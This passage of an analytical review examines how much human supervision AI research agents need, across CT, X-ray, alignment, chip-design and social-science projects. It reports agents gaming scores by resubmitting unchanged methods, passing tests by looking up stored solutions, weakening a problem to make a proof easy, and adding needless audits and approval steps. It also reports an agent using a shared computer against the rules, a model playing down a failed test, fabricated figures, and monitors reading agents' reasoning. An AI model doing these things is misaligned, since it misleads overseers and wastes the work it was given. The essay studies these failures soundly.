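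Someone therefore had to look at the images and judge whether they were physically plausible. The agent kept missing very clear artifacts, so Maier and colleagues treated numbers as the source of truth. But they could trust the numbers only once the pipeline was right.

The estimate of a few hours for the solvers is uncertain because nobody measured the time. Maier and colleagues counted the commits (saved changes) that altered the source code and assumed 7.5 minutes of human work for each. At that rate, 40 commits would take five hours, but they would take 20 hours if each needed half an hour. The method also assigns the same time to a change that followed a one-line prompt as to one that followed an hour of studying images. Maier and colleagues conclude that instructing an agent takes far less work than coding by hand. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group that coded the same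 solvers by hand.

Human suggestions also affected the search for a new, very small solver, and a person came up with the idea of building it from parts of the others. On the breast images, the agent worked alone for 20 iterations and levelled off at a score of about 0.50. An operator then began suggesting directions it had not tried, and the score rose to 0.62 over the next 20 iterations. The agent never ran the second 20 iterations alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the suggestions. Pointing the agent toward the design that had worked on the patient scans did not help, because the design did not transfer to the breast images.

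The CT team froze its score and computed results on the final test images only once, after the search had ended. This protected the test better than an instruction would have, since the agent had no test scores to tune toward. The frozen score also kept the agent from redefining success, but the researchers still had to ask whether success on noiseless data meant anything for realistic data. The best solver on noiseless breast images scored 0.89, but its score fell to zero when the researchers added mild noise to the measurements, while another solver's score rose from 0.72 to 0.93. Retraining on noisy images restored much of the original ranking.

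### Agents at a physical instrument

In Luthra and colleagues' three X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a lead agent passed the scientist's aims to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next position to measure and plotted the results. The agents mapped films of tiny particles, mostly nanorods, to find where the rods stood upright and where they lay flat.

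Mistakes with a physical instrument can be harder to undo than mistakes in a simulation. The instrument can make only one measurement at a time, access to it is scarce, and measuring can change the sample permanently. The scientist could disconnect the agents at any time by closing the program that linked them to the instrument, and the motors had fixed limits. The agent that ran the instrument was so cautious that it asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly.

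The auditor agent worked through the complete transcripts, about 4,800 messages between the scientist and the agents and among the agents themselves, in three steps:

1. It labelled the main purpose of each message, such as an idea, a decision, a correction or a question, without seeing who had sent it.
2. It extracted the separate contributions, since one message can contain several.
3. It linked them, for example a decision to the idea it adopted, or a correction to the mistaken claim. A link counted only if at least two of three model-based checks confirmed it.

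From the log, the auditor credited the scientist with 557 decisions and could link 226 of them to a specific code edit. In each experiment, the first edit typically came within three or four minutes of the decision. The scientist also asked for 23 measurable changes to the running experiment, such as a new objective or search region. Half of these were first measured within 22 minutes of the request.

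The scientist sent 16 to 19 per cent of the messages but wrote 52 to 74 per cent of those that mainly asked a question. These shares are approximate. Two people who labelled a sample of 60 messages by purpose agreed only moderately with each other and with the auditor, though the sample was chosen to include hard cases.

The scientist did much of the validation by looking at plots. In one case, the scientist had asked for a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the plot showed that the positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but the program misapplied it, and the agent that chose the positions corrected the code. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted toward the wrong structure, and that the analysis had assigned directions to rods where the data had no valid peak. Agents usually found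 the cause of such problems in code and logs and made nearly all the repairs. The scientist made only one in the three experiments.

Operational matters, such as connecting programs, fell from 54 per cent of the contributions in the first experiment to 39 per cent in the third, as questions of method and science took up more of the work. The scientist's share in catching the specialist agents' errors rose from 12 to 26 per cent between the same two experiments. This fits the idea that human checking matters more once the work turns from set-up to interpretation. But the scientist's share was still 12 per cent in the second experiment, where operational matters had already declined, and all three sessions involved the same scientist.

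### Where supervision was needed, and the missing hours

Across these projects, people were most involved where an automatic test was missing or not yet trusted. They settled definitions, judged whether the geometry was physically correct, looked for implausible plots and decided what to claim. Where a fixed test existed, as for the CT solvers, the agents could work for long stretches with little help. In the stellar-spectroscopy project described in *AI Agents as a Research Team*, people approved milestones, model changes and manuscript text, while the agents caught an evaluation that had used the wrong preprocessing.

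Part of this pattern comes from rules people set in advance. Gao and colleagues reserved certain decisions for humans from the start, and Badea and colleagues call their arrangement "intentionally conservative". Only experiments that vary the approval gates can test whether the agent would have chosen wrongly without them, because a record of a physicist's approval does not show this. The CT and X-ray projects are better evidence on this point, because much of the need for supervision became apparent during the work. Maier and colleagues, for example, did not decide beforehand that the geometry pipeline would need the most supervision.

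The lack of reliable time measurements is a more serious weakness. Gao and colleagues did not record active human time in a usable form, so they claim no speed-up. Badea and colleagues do not report how many hours the physicists spent on checks. Neither paper therefore shows which stage took the most supervisor time.

The times in the X-ray transcripts show how long a step lasted, not how long the scientist was paying attention. Setting up an experiment took 100 to 133 minutes, compared with roughly six hours in earlier practice at the same instrument. This comparison may understate the saving, since the older method typically needed three experts and the new one needed one scientist. But it also leaves out the work of preparing the agents' instructions, and nobody set up the same experiment both ways, so the saving may be smaller than it appears.

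To obtain better evidence, Gao and colleagues propose having agents repeat many published analyses with the answers hidden. Researchers would record their own active time, the number and type of their interventions, and how many tasks the agents finished without help.

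## Algorithm and machine-learning research with automatic scoring

The CT solvers needed little supervision because the agent could score each change within minutes. Much research on algorithms and machine learning works this way, and it is the strongest case for agents needing little human judgment. If testing an idea takes half an hour and costs little, nobody has to know in advance which ideas are good, because the agent can try a hundred and fifty and keep the best. An expert who can predict which ideas will work then mainly saves the agent some failed attempts. This argument assumes that the score reliably measures what the researchers want.

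### Agents and 28 safety researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain small language models that misbehave. The paper covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy) and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). Two of the authors are at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models can do safety research.

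For each kind of misbehaviour, four agents first compiled a survey of published methods. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method.
2. Describe the method in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another AI agent that checks it against the rules.
4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
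5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring.

The scoring program used three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each one it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages across benchmarks, so if a method fails to improve on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero. Closing 60, 60 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks gives an overall score of 33 per cent. An agent therefore can't succeed by training for one test and ignoring the others.

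According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. For all ten, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, from an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reported that agents outperformed human researchers on a single problem.

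Chen and colleagues do not treat their comparison as a direct contest, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it probably includes some luck. The test used a geometric mean, so a zero on one benchmark made the whole score zero. This was especially hard on people with one attempt, because a researcher who saw such a zero might have fixed the method the same day. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities too much to count.

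One of Anthropic's charts makes the difference between the agents and the humans look larger than it was. For deception, it shows 85 per cent for the agents and 20 per cent for the humans. The agents' figure averages the final results of several runs, each of which had already selected its best method, while the humans' figure averages all six of their proposals. According to Anthropic's text, the agents' best method was only 20 per cent ahead of the best human one.

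In an experiment more directly relevant to supervision, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents did not need a human to choose their direction. It does not show that human ideas are worthless, because the agents in every run read a survey of the same human-written literature, and those given a human idea could abandon it after a fair try.

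The agents may also have learned little new from the human ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. Both drew on published work that had already used this technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent, though this was a single run.

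### What people set, and what the score missed

People chose the ten problems, the models and the benchmarks. For each candidate benchmark, they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses to check that the official answers were right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. They also banned the agents from using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.

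AI monitors enforced the rules and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but none of the 39 became a reported result. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned, "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." The monitors could read such reasoning because the agents wrote it down, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

The scoring was weaker at detecting side effects. A method failed the capability check if the trained model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions had a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score could fall by up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and the method would still pass.

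All ten reported methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop passed the check on its own. But if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, the chance of ten falls out of ten would be about one in a thousand. Chen and colleagues report the drops in an appendix and state that the check only rules out a collapse. Anthropic overstates the result in its summary by writing that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities". A program could have tested for a pattern across all ten problems, but only if someone had thought to include that test.

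The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

### Ten weeks on one network design

The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin supervised also had an automatic score, the accuracy of an image-recognition network on test images. Over ten weeks, the agent ran about a hundred experiments, changing one thing at a time. The network could compare channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern across the image, but it was not allowed to use the more common method of comparing positions in the image. The full list of recorded interventions is short.

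| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start | Set the question, the limits, the budget and the working routine |
| Phase 1 (small images, 10 classes) | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job |
| End of phase 1 | Gave it access to the literature, required citations and permitted changes to the code |
| Start of phase 2 (100 classes) | Allowed a larger network, set a harder dataset and told the agent to retune its training settings |
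| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes |
| During phase 2 | Made it read the full log each session and introduced a summary document |
| End of phase 2 | Demanded bold ideas and a novelty check, and offered a menu of five directions |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the programme |

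The agent chose the experiments, changed the code and interpreted the results. Accuracy on the 10-class images rose from 69.7 to 96.6 per cent. About four-fifths of this gain came from the first experiment, which added a standard processing layer to each block of the network. That experiment is logged as a change of settings, so the option was presumably already in the code that people had provided.

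The agent also found that one attention "head", the unit that makes the comparisons, worked better than several, and it tested this twice. Networks that compare positions usually use several heads, but Safdar and Saadeldin note that a published network that compares channels already uses a single head for the same reason.

Progress slowed after the first 13 experiments. The next 29 raised accuracy by one percentage point in total, and the last 12 of those failed. The agent kept proposing small changes to settings until people gave it access to the literature and permission to change the code. The share of experiments that changed code then rose from 5 to 76 per cent, and accuracy rose by another 1.5 points over about 20 experiments.

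The intervention seems to have helped, but it needed little expertise in network design, since anyone, or a program, can count 12 failures in a row. The people may also have removed an obstacle they had created. Safdar and Saadeldin describe permission to edit code as new at this point, though elsewhere they list code editing among the agent's original tools. If the agent had believed it could change only settings, its instructions partly caused the plateau.

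Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the agent does not detect such plateaus by itself. Their account of phase 3, however, suggests that it recognised the plateau but did not act on it. Its notes included the advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it then proposed another variation of the same design. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest reserving one experiment in every few for a mechanism that the agent has never tried, which would replace a human reminder with a rule, but they have not tested this.

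In phase 3 the agent accepted only 2 of 18 changes, and accuracy rose from 77.65 to 77.91 per cent. The larger gain came from a low-rank design, which compresses the comparison between channels. People had included low-rank designs on the menu, so they had some influence on the phase's best result. The result is weak because the new network also had 20 per cent more parameters and the team did not repeat the run.

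The list of nine interventions also omits repairs that Safdar and Saadeldin describe in an appendix, including a script that blocked the agent from training networks on a shared login computer, which it had tried to do twice. They also report one to two hours of passive oversight a day during active phases. At five active days a week for ten weeks, this would come to 50 to 100 hours, compared with Schwartz's 50 to 60, though Safdar and Saadeldin mostly watched for technical failures.

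### A language model as supervisor

Failures of this technical kind are the easiest to hand to another agent. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank Morgan Stanley that ran whole campaigns without human intervention. A user supplies a dataset and a goal. Agents powered by a model such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 then explore the data, build a scoring program and run up to 50 experiments.

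A supervisor agent intervenes when more than 40 per cent of recent experiments have failed. It reads the error logs, looks for a common cause and rewrites the background notes that every other agent receives. This suits repeated errors that stop a program from running. In one GPT-5.2 campaign, 38 per cent of the experiments failed, largely because of changes to the machine-learning library PyTorch. One corrected instruction can prevent the same crash in every later experiment. The one-time fixes in the copper-zinc campaign worked in much the same way, but a person had to write them.

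The failure rate reveals much less about experiments that finish with a wrong answer. One task was to train a small language model and measure how well it predicts unseen text, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss × log₂(e) / bytes per token

Here the loss is the model's average prediction error per token. A loss of 2.1 with four-byte tokens gives about 0.76. GPT-5.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, never got this conversion right in 33 experiments, and its results ranged from zero to infinity. It found the fault itself, but only after using up its budget. A supervisor that waits for failed runs could miss such a fault, because a program can finish and still calculate the wrong number.

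Hogan and colleagues designed a different safeguard for the score. Before the experiments begin, a critic agent that has not seen the builder's reasoning checks the scoring program. On a traffic-forecasting task, the critic found a serious error in the program, which could sometimes give a model data from the period it was supposed to predict. This could have made forecasts look better than they were without causing a crash.

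The campaigns also show how easily a chance result can look like the effect of an intervention. Hogan and colleagues ran the experimental phase of the language-model task five times with identical inputs, and the best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, where lower is better. A single run without the system's "playbook", a shared record of lessons from earlier experiments, scored 0.994, which they describe as 2.5 per cent worse than the full system. But the five full runs also averaged 0.994, so the comparison provides no evidence that the playbook helped. A person who makes a suggestion halfway through a single run, as in the CT project, could get credit for a lucky result in the same way.

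### Human advice in chip design

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, are unusually open about the mixed value of their own advice. One professor and seven students at Fudan University supervised eight projects on algorithms for chip-design software, several outside their expertise. They set demanding goals and mostly left the methods to the agents, which ran on GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek models. The agents could not approve their own work. Separate programs scored the software, and the proofs went through independent reviews meant to refute them.

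Two of the human suggestions were technical. One project aimed to speed up a program that replaces small parts of a circuit and estimates how each replacement affects the circuit's timing. The agents tried predicting those estimates, but this gave no stable gain. A human suggested processing all the candidates for one decision as a batch, which worked better. In all 250 test decisions, the faster program made the same choice as the original. Its advantage shrank when it was later compared with stronger programs.

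The other suggestion came in a project that chose between alternative versions of a circuit. Someone proposed feeding information about electrical resistance and capacitance back into the choice, but this did not improve the results. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their advice was a hypothesis to test. Two cases are too few to estimate how often an expert's suggestion helps, but they show that a score is valuable even with an expert present, because it can be used to test the supervisor's ideas as well as the agent's. A bad suggestion then uses some computing time but need not end up in the conclusion.

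People can also do harm by changing the working routine. In the network-design programme, someone, presumably a team member, temporarily removed the fixed template for log entries to save tokens. Safdar and Saadeldin report that the agent's decisions became measurably worse.

Other useful interventions in the chip projects contained no technical idea. In a project on placement, which decides where the components go on a chip, agents abandoned the original problem by adding restrictions that made a theorem easy to prove. The researchers rejected these restrictions. To do this, they had to understand the goal but did not need to know the solution. The finished placement program still missed its target of a 5 per cent improvement.

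Sometimes the best intervention was to remove work. The agents tended to add audits, documents and approval steps until these displaced the research. In a project on simplifying logic circuits, 4 of the 16 interventions that Zhu and colleagues selected cut back such procedures. For example, the researchers told agents to review only material issues and dropped a rule that required experiments before theoretical work. Because the 16 were selected, this share can't be taken as a rate for all their interventions, but the cases show that a supervisor can help without supplying any knowledge of circuits.

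Cutting checks can be risky, however. Zhu and colleagues cite a software study in which discouraging new test files lowered the success rates of a Kimi model by 2.6 percentage points and a DeepSeek model by 1.8. But encouraging GPT-5.2 to write tests increased its output by 19.8 per cent and did not help it solve more tasks.

Zhu and colleagues' own project on programmable chips shows which checks are worth keeping. An early version of the program passed hundreds of tests and returned correct circuits, but it was recognising familiar inputs and looking up stored solutions. The general method it was supposed to use did not exist. Testing it on inputs missing from the archive revealed this at once. Carlini had warned of this danger with his compiler. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask whether a check could change the next decision, which another hundred tests on familiar inputs could not have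 done.

The evidence on human effort is weaker. The supervising author estimated afterwards that the work took a few active hours a week. AI also wrote all the paper's prose, though the human authors checked the material and take responsibility for it.

### When researchers judge the result

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that a benchmark could not evaluate. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

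The same model, Opus 4.8, beat the researchers' one-shot ideas in Chen and colleagues' study. The contrast suggests that results depend heavily on the kind of task, although the studies also differed in many other ways. Two papers are also a small sample, and the judges had already worked on the questions, which may have influenced what they expected from a good answer. Still, the agents could complete the engineering without producing research that experts would accept.

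Better scores in the chip projects also did not guarantee useful results. In the project on alternative circuit versions, agents found the exact optimum of a mathematical model of the chip, but the resulting physical design could be worse. In another project, on the timing of clock signals, a new method reduced the number of calls to a slow solver, but solving the whole problem at once was faster still. In both cases, a second measurement closer to the real goal revealed the problem, and someone had to decide that the first was not enough.

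Some research may have no such measurement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and are hard for people to supervise. Agents could then produce a convincing safety case with errors that neither they nor the human reviewers notice. Adding a human reviewer does not solve this if the reviewer's judgment is also unreliable.

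Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. Even an ordinary failure can lack a benchmark if it is new or rare, and the agents then have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would build a test automatically from a few examples of a new failure. A person or another system would first have to notice the failure and recognise that it matters.

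## Experiments that vary when the human intervenes

Most of the projects described so far ran once, under one supervisor, so their records cannot show how the work would have gone with more or less supervision. A few studies from 2026 gave agents similar tasks under different supervision arrangements and compared the results. These studies are the closest thing to causal evidence about supervision, although the one that tested the most arrangements used a script in place of a human.

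### Seven ways of supervising one system

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that takes a research idea through 23 fixed stages, from literature search to finished paper. They ran it on GPT-5.3-Codex and gave it ten small machine-learning topics, such as which data-scaling method suits a simple classifier, with experiments that could finish within ten minutes on one processor core. They ran each topic under seven modes of supervision, for a total of 70 runs.

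The "human" was guidance that the researchers had prepared and the system received at certain stages. Modes that covered the same stage received the same guidance there. Papers were scored from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 counted as acceptance.

| Mode | Where the scripted expert intervened | Papers completed (of 10) | Mean score of completed papers | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
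| Gate-Only | Choice of literature, experiment design, final quality review | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Choice of literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, paper draft, final quality review | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six stages of the two modes above | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
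| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages, mostly with a plain approval | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few targeted interventions work better than either full autonomy or constant approval. Their claim about full autonomy is plausible, since CoPilot scored 3.21 points higher than Full-Auto on topics where both modes completed a paper.

The case against constant approval is weaker. CoPilot's acceptance rate of 87.5 per cent leaves out the two topics on which it completed no paper. Across all ten topics, CoPilot had seven papers accepted and Step-by-Step had five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a missing paper counts as 1, the lowest score, CoPilot's lead in mean score shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.8.

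It is also hard to see why Step-by-Step should do worse. It receives the same guidance as CoPilot at the same stages, and adds approvals at the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that these approvals "add noise without information", but a scripted approval should do little harm. Probably the best argument against constant approval is that a person who has to approve 23 steps may get bored and stop reading. The experiment can't test this because its approvals are scripted.

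CoPilot also had the extra ability to pause when the system was uncertain, which may explain why the paper gives two different counts of interventions. The results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. If the counts in the text are right, human intervention in the best mode was not sparse.

Gate-Only is better evidence for sparse supervision. With three interventions, it completed all ten papers and had five accepted, the same results as Step-by-Step achieved with 23. But the equal results are partly due to the experiment's design, since most of Step-by-Step's additional interventions contained no advice.

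### How much of the difference is luck

Each mode ran once per topic, and the same system can produce quite different papers from the same idea. Post-Experiment, for example, is identical to Full-Auto until the experiments end, yet it completed six papers and Full-Auto completed eight. Eleven of the 13 incomplete runs in the study stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper unless it has usable measurements. Guidance given after the experiments is very unlikely to have destroyed existing measurements, so the gap of two papers is probably due to chance. That gap is as large as the one in accepted papers between CoPilot and Step-by-Step.

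In another test, Liu and colleagues ran Full-Auto three times per topic and kept the best result. The two extra attempts, made without a human, raised the mean score to 5.62, above every single-run mode except CoPilot, though only three of the ten papers were accepted. Repeating all 70 runs ten times would settle much of the uncertainty in these comparisons and, at $3 to $15 a run, would cost roughly $2,000 to $10,000.

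The scoring is another weakness. The scores for the one topic that Liu and colleagues describe in detail came from the system's own final quality review, a stage at which CoPilot receives guidance. In a separate comparison on 25 topics, two AI reviewers graded the code, its execution and the analysis against a detailed rubric. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596, a much smaller lead. That comparison leaves out the writing, which some of CoPilot's guidance addresses, but it covers more topics and uses a stricter procedure.

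*PaperClaw* reports an even smaller difference. A Claude model gave an autonomous paper 6.5 and a human-steered one 7.0, although the text calls this a tie at 7.0. The papers were on different topics, so the comparison is weak evidence about steering. A third paper, from an autonomous run that had stalled before measuring anything, scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* concludes that steering mainly helps the weakest runs, but nobody tried to rescue the stalled run. In the AutoResearchClaw experiment, CoPilot completed no more papers than Full-Auto, so its advantage came from better papers and not from rescuing runs that would have failed.

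### Early and late intervention

Early guidance mostly concerned whether an experiment was feasible. On one topic, it cut the system's planned 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and named suitable statistical tests. Late guidance concerned whether the paper claimed more than the measurements supported, but it could not supply missing measurements.

Early guidance alone raised the mean score by 0.25 points over Full-Auto, and late guidance alone raised it by 1.05. CoPilot, which combined the two, raised it by 3.24. Liu and colleagues infer that early and late guidance complement each other, since a paper needs both a sound experiment and an honest write-up. This is sensible, but Step-by-Step also combined them and gained only 1.16. The late-only mean is also somewhat inflated because it covers only the six topics on which the agent got usable results. The early-only and late-only modes each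 had three papers accepted, so the experiment does not show whether early or late intervention is better.

On one topic, the agent had to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimate how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the old data. In Full-Auto, all eight methods gave the same result, an error of zero. The numbers were real measurements, so they passed the system's check for invented figures. The agent then wrote a paper that could not answer its research question and that scored 4.

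In CoPilot, the agent had guidance to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one fitted the time limit, and that the logs supported every claim in the paper. The agent then obtained distinct results from nine procedures, and the paper scored 8. If someone wrote this guidance after seeing the zeros, CoPilot benefited from hindsight. In the Full-Auto run, an automatic checker had flagged the identical results, but the run continued. A rule that stopped the run at that warning might have done as well as the scripted expert.

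### Three human decisions in social science

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, used real people as supervisors and graders. Their agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote short empirical studies, each based on one of four datasets: three modern health surveys and a population register from Qing-dynasty China. Half of the 200 main runs used a supervised arrangement called HLER, and the other half ran without human decisions.

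| Stage | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Model proposes, a person chooses | Model decides |
| Building the dataset | Fixed code | Code written by the model |
| Causal argument | Model proposes and criticises, a person reviews | Model decides |
| Statistical estimates | Fixed code | Code written by the model |
| Draft and review | Model | Model |
| Publication | A person decides | The run simply continues to the end |

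Economists call the argument for treating a correlation in the data as a causal effect an "identification strategy." People had to approve this argument before they saw the final estimates, for the same reason that Gao and colleagues froze their definitions in the collider study. The fixed code similarly prevents both the model and people from quietly adjusting a calculation to get a better answer.

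Three experts with doctorate-level training graded every run without being told which arrangement had produced it, and the majority decided each grade. Agreement among the experts was substantial. The researchers fixed the design and grading rules in advance.

| Outcome | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Question feasible with the data | 83% | 37% |
| Causal argument credible | 65% | 31% |
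| Report consistent with the estimates | 78% | 29% |
| Run counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

The last row seems inconsistent with the others. Thirty-five of the 100 supervised runs lacked a credible causal argument, but only 16 counted as failures, because the grading counted a run as a success if a person spotted a flaw and refused to publish. At least 19 flawed runs must have counted as successes under this rule.

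The rule makes sense if the aim is to keep false claims out of print, but only the supervised arrangement had someone who could refuse a paper, and a supervisor who refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero. Zhu, Wang and Zhang do not report how many papers people refused. Without the rule, at least 35 supervised runs would count as flawed, against 72 unsupervised ones, which is still a large improvement. The experts can't have been entirely blind, because only the supervised arrangement could produce a record ending in a human refusal.

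One refused study asked whether a rural health-insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation, measured in blood samples. It compared rural residents, who got the insurance, with urban residents, who did not. This comparison is valid only if the two groups were following parallel trends beforehand, and the fixed code showed clearly that they were not. The model played down the problem in its early drafts and treated it as more serious in later reviews, and a person finally refused to publish the paper. The person's authority mattered, but detecting the problem took no special insight, because the test had already failed and a program could have blocked the paper.

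In another case, the model corrected itself. It first presented a link between health insurance and outpatient spending as an effect of the insurance. During review, it changed this to only an association, because people often changed insurance when they retired and poor health can lead to retirement.

### Separating the people from the code

The main experiment changed the human decisions and the fixed code at the same time, and it also gave the supervised arrangement extra approval agents. Zhu, Wang and Zhang therefore ran 80 more studies on two of the datasets, with 20 runs for each combination.

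| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

With fixed code in place, human decisions led to three fewer failures in 20 runs, which could be chance. Across both rows, human decisions reduced the failure rate by 20 percentage points and fixed code reduced it by 30. Human decisions therefore account for much less of the headline fourfold improvement than the paper's title suggests, and some of their share may come from refusals that counted as successes. Removing both safeguards added only two more failures than the separate effects of removing each would predict, and the researchers call this result exploratory.

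It is unclear how the fixed code helped. In the main experiment, faulty data processing was the main problem in only one failed run under each arrangement. Zhu, Wang and Zhang take this to confirm that fixed code is reliable, but the model's own code did equally well by that measure. The graders recorded only the most serious fault in each failed run, so the count may omit lesser coding errors.

The largest drop was in invented references and facts, from 21 failed runs to 3. People may have caught these at the publication stage, but software can do part of this checking. AutoResearchClaw, for example, looks up every reference in several databases and removes those that appear to be invented.

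The study found that the arrangement as a whole reduced failures. It did not record how long people spent on a decision or what they looked at, or test whether two supervisors would have made the same decision, so it can't show how careful a supervisor has to be for the arrangement to work.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

Zhu, Wang and Zhang also offer a mathematical model of why human attention should be valuable. An agent produces N drafts of a piece of work and keeps the best. The quality of each draft follows a Fréchet distribution, which allows for occasional drafts that are far better than the rest. The probability that a draft is no better than x is

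P(quality ≤ x) = exp(−(x/s)^(−a))

Here s sets the general level of quality and a the shape. A small a means that outstanding drafts are relatively common. The best of N drafts is no better than x only if all N are no better than x, so one multiplies this probability by itself N times:

P(best ≤ x) = exp(−N(x/s)^(−a))

This is the same distribution with s replaced by s × N^(1/a). The expected quality of the best draft therefore grows as N^(1/a), provided a is greater than 1 so that an average exists. When a = 3, writing eight drafts doubles the expected quality and writing a thousand raises it tenfold, but when a = 10, writing a thousand only about doubles it.

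The calculation holds only if the agent recognises the best draft. If it picks one at random, the expected quality is the same as if it had written only one. If it recognises the best of a thousand drafts one time in five and otherwise picks at random, the expected gain falls from 10 times to about 2.8 times (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1).

A selector can also pick worse drafts over better ones. When Liu and colleagues removed AutoResearchClaw's check on numbers, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of the five contained values that no experiment had produced. If a selector accepts such papers, generating more drafts gives it more chances to pick one with convincing but fabricated results.

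In the model itself, the human does not do the choosing. The agent selects the best draft, and human attention reduces a "coordination burden" that grows with the number of drafts. Leaving out general oversight of the project, quality is proportional to

N^(1/a) × exp(−aN e^(−g))

where g is the effect of human attention at the approval gate. With a = 3 and no attention (g = 0), writing a second draft multiplies quality by 1.26 through the better choice and by 0.05 through the extra burden, so it does far more harm than good. For a thousand drafts to be the best number, human attention would have to cut the burden by a factor of 9,000. The tenfold gain would then shrink to about sevenfold.

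The model also gives the share of a supervisor's effort that should go to the gate, with the rest going to general oversight:

share = (1/p) × ln(aNp/r)

Here p and r are the productivity of effort at the gate and in general oversight. With p = 10, r = 1 and a = 3, the share is 34 per cent for one draft, 57 per cent for ten and 80 per cent for a hundred. If the gate is unproductive enough, the formula gives a share of zero or less, and the best choice under the model is to have no gate.

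These results depend heavily on the assumed form of the burden, which Zhu, Wang and Zhang chose because it was the simplest one that matched their claims. The formula therefore illustrates the value of human attention but is not evidence for it. The experiment did not vary the number of drafts, so it did not test the central part of the model.

They tested one prediction, that supervision helps most where the data are least familiar to the language model. They used the number of search results in PubMed, a database of medical literature, as a rough measure of familiarity.

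| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures without supervision | Failures with supervision | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 52 |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 56 |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 44 |
| Qing-dynasty register | 2 | 88% | 16% | 72 |

The register fits the prediction well, but the retirement study, the second least familiar dataset, has the smallest gain. The support therefore comes essentially from one dataset, with 25 runs under each arrangement.

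### Five minutes of steering

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* compares a long unattended run with a very small amount of human input. Prolific sells access to human participants for research, so it has an interest in finding that people are needed to steer agents and to judge their results.

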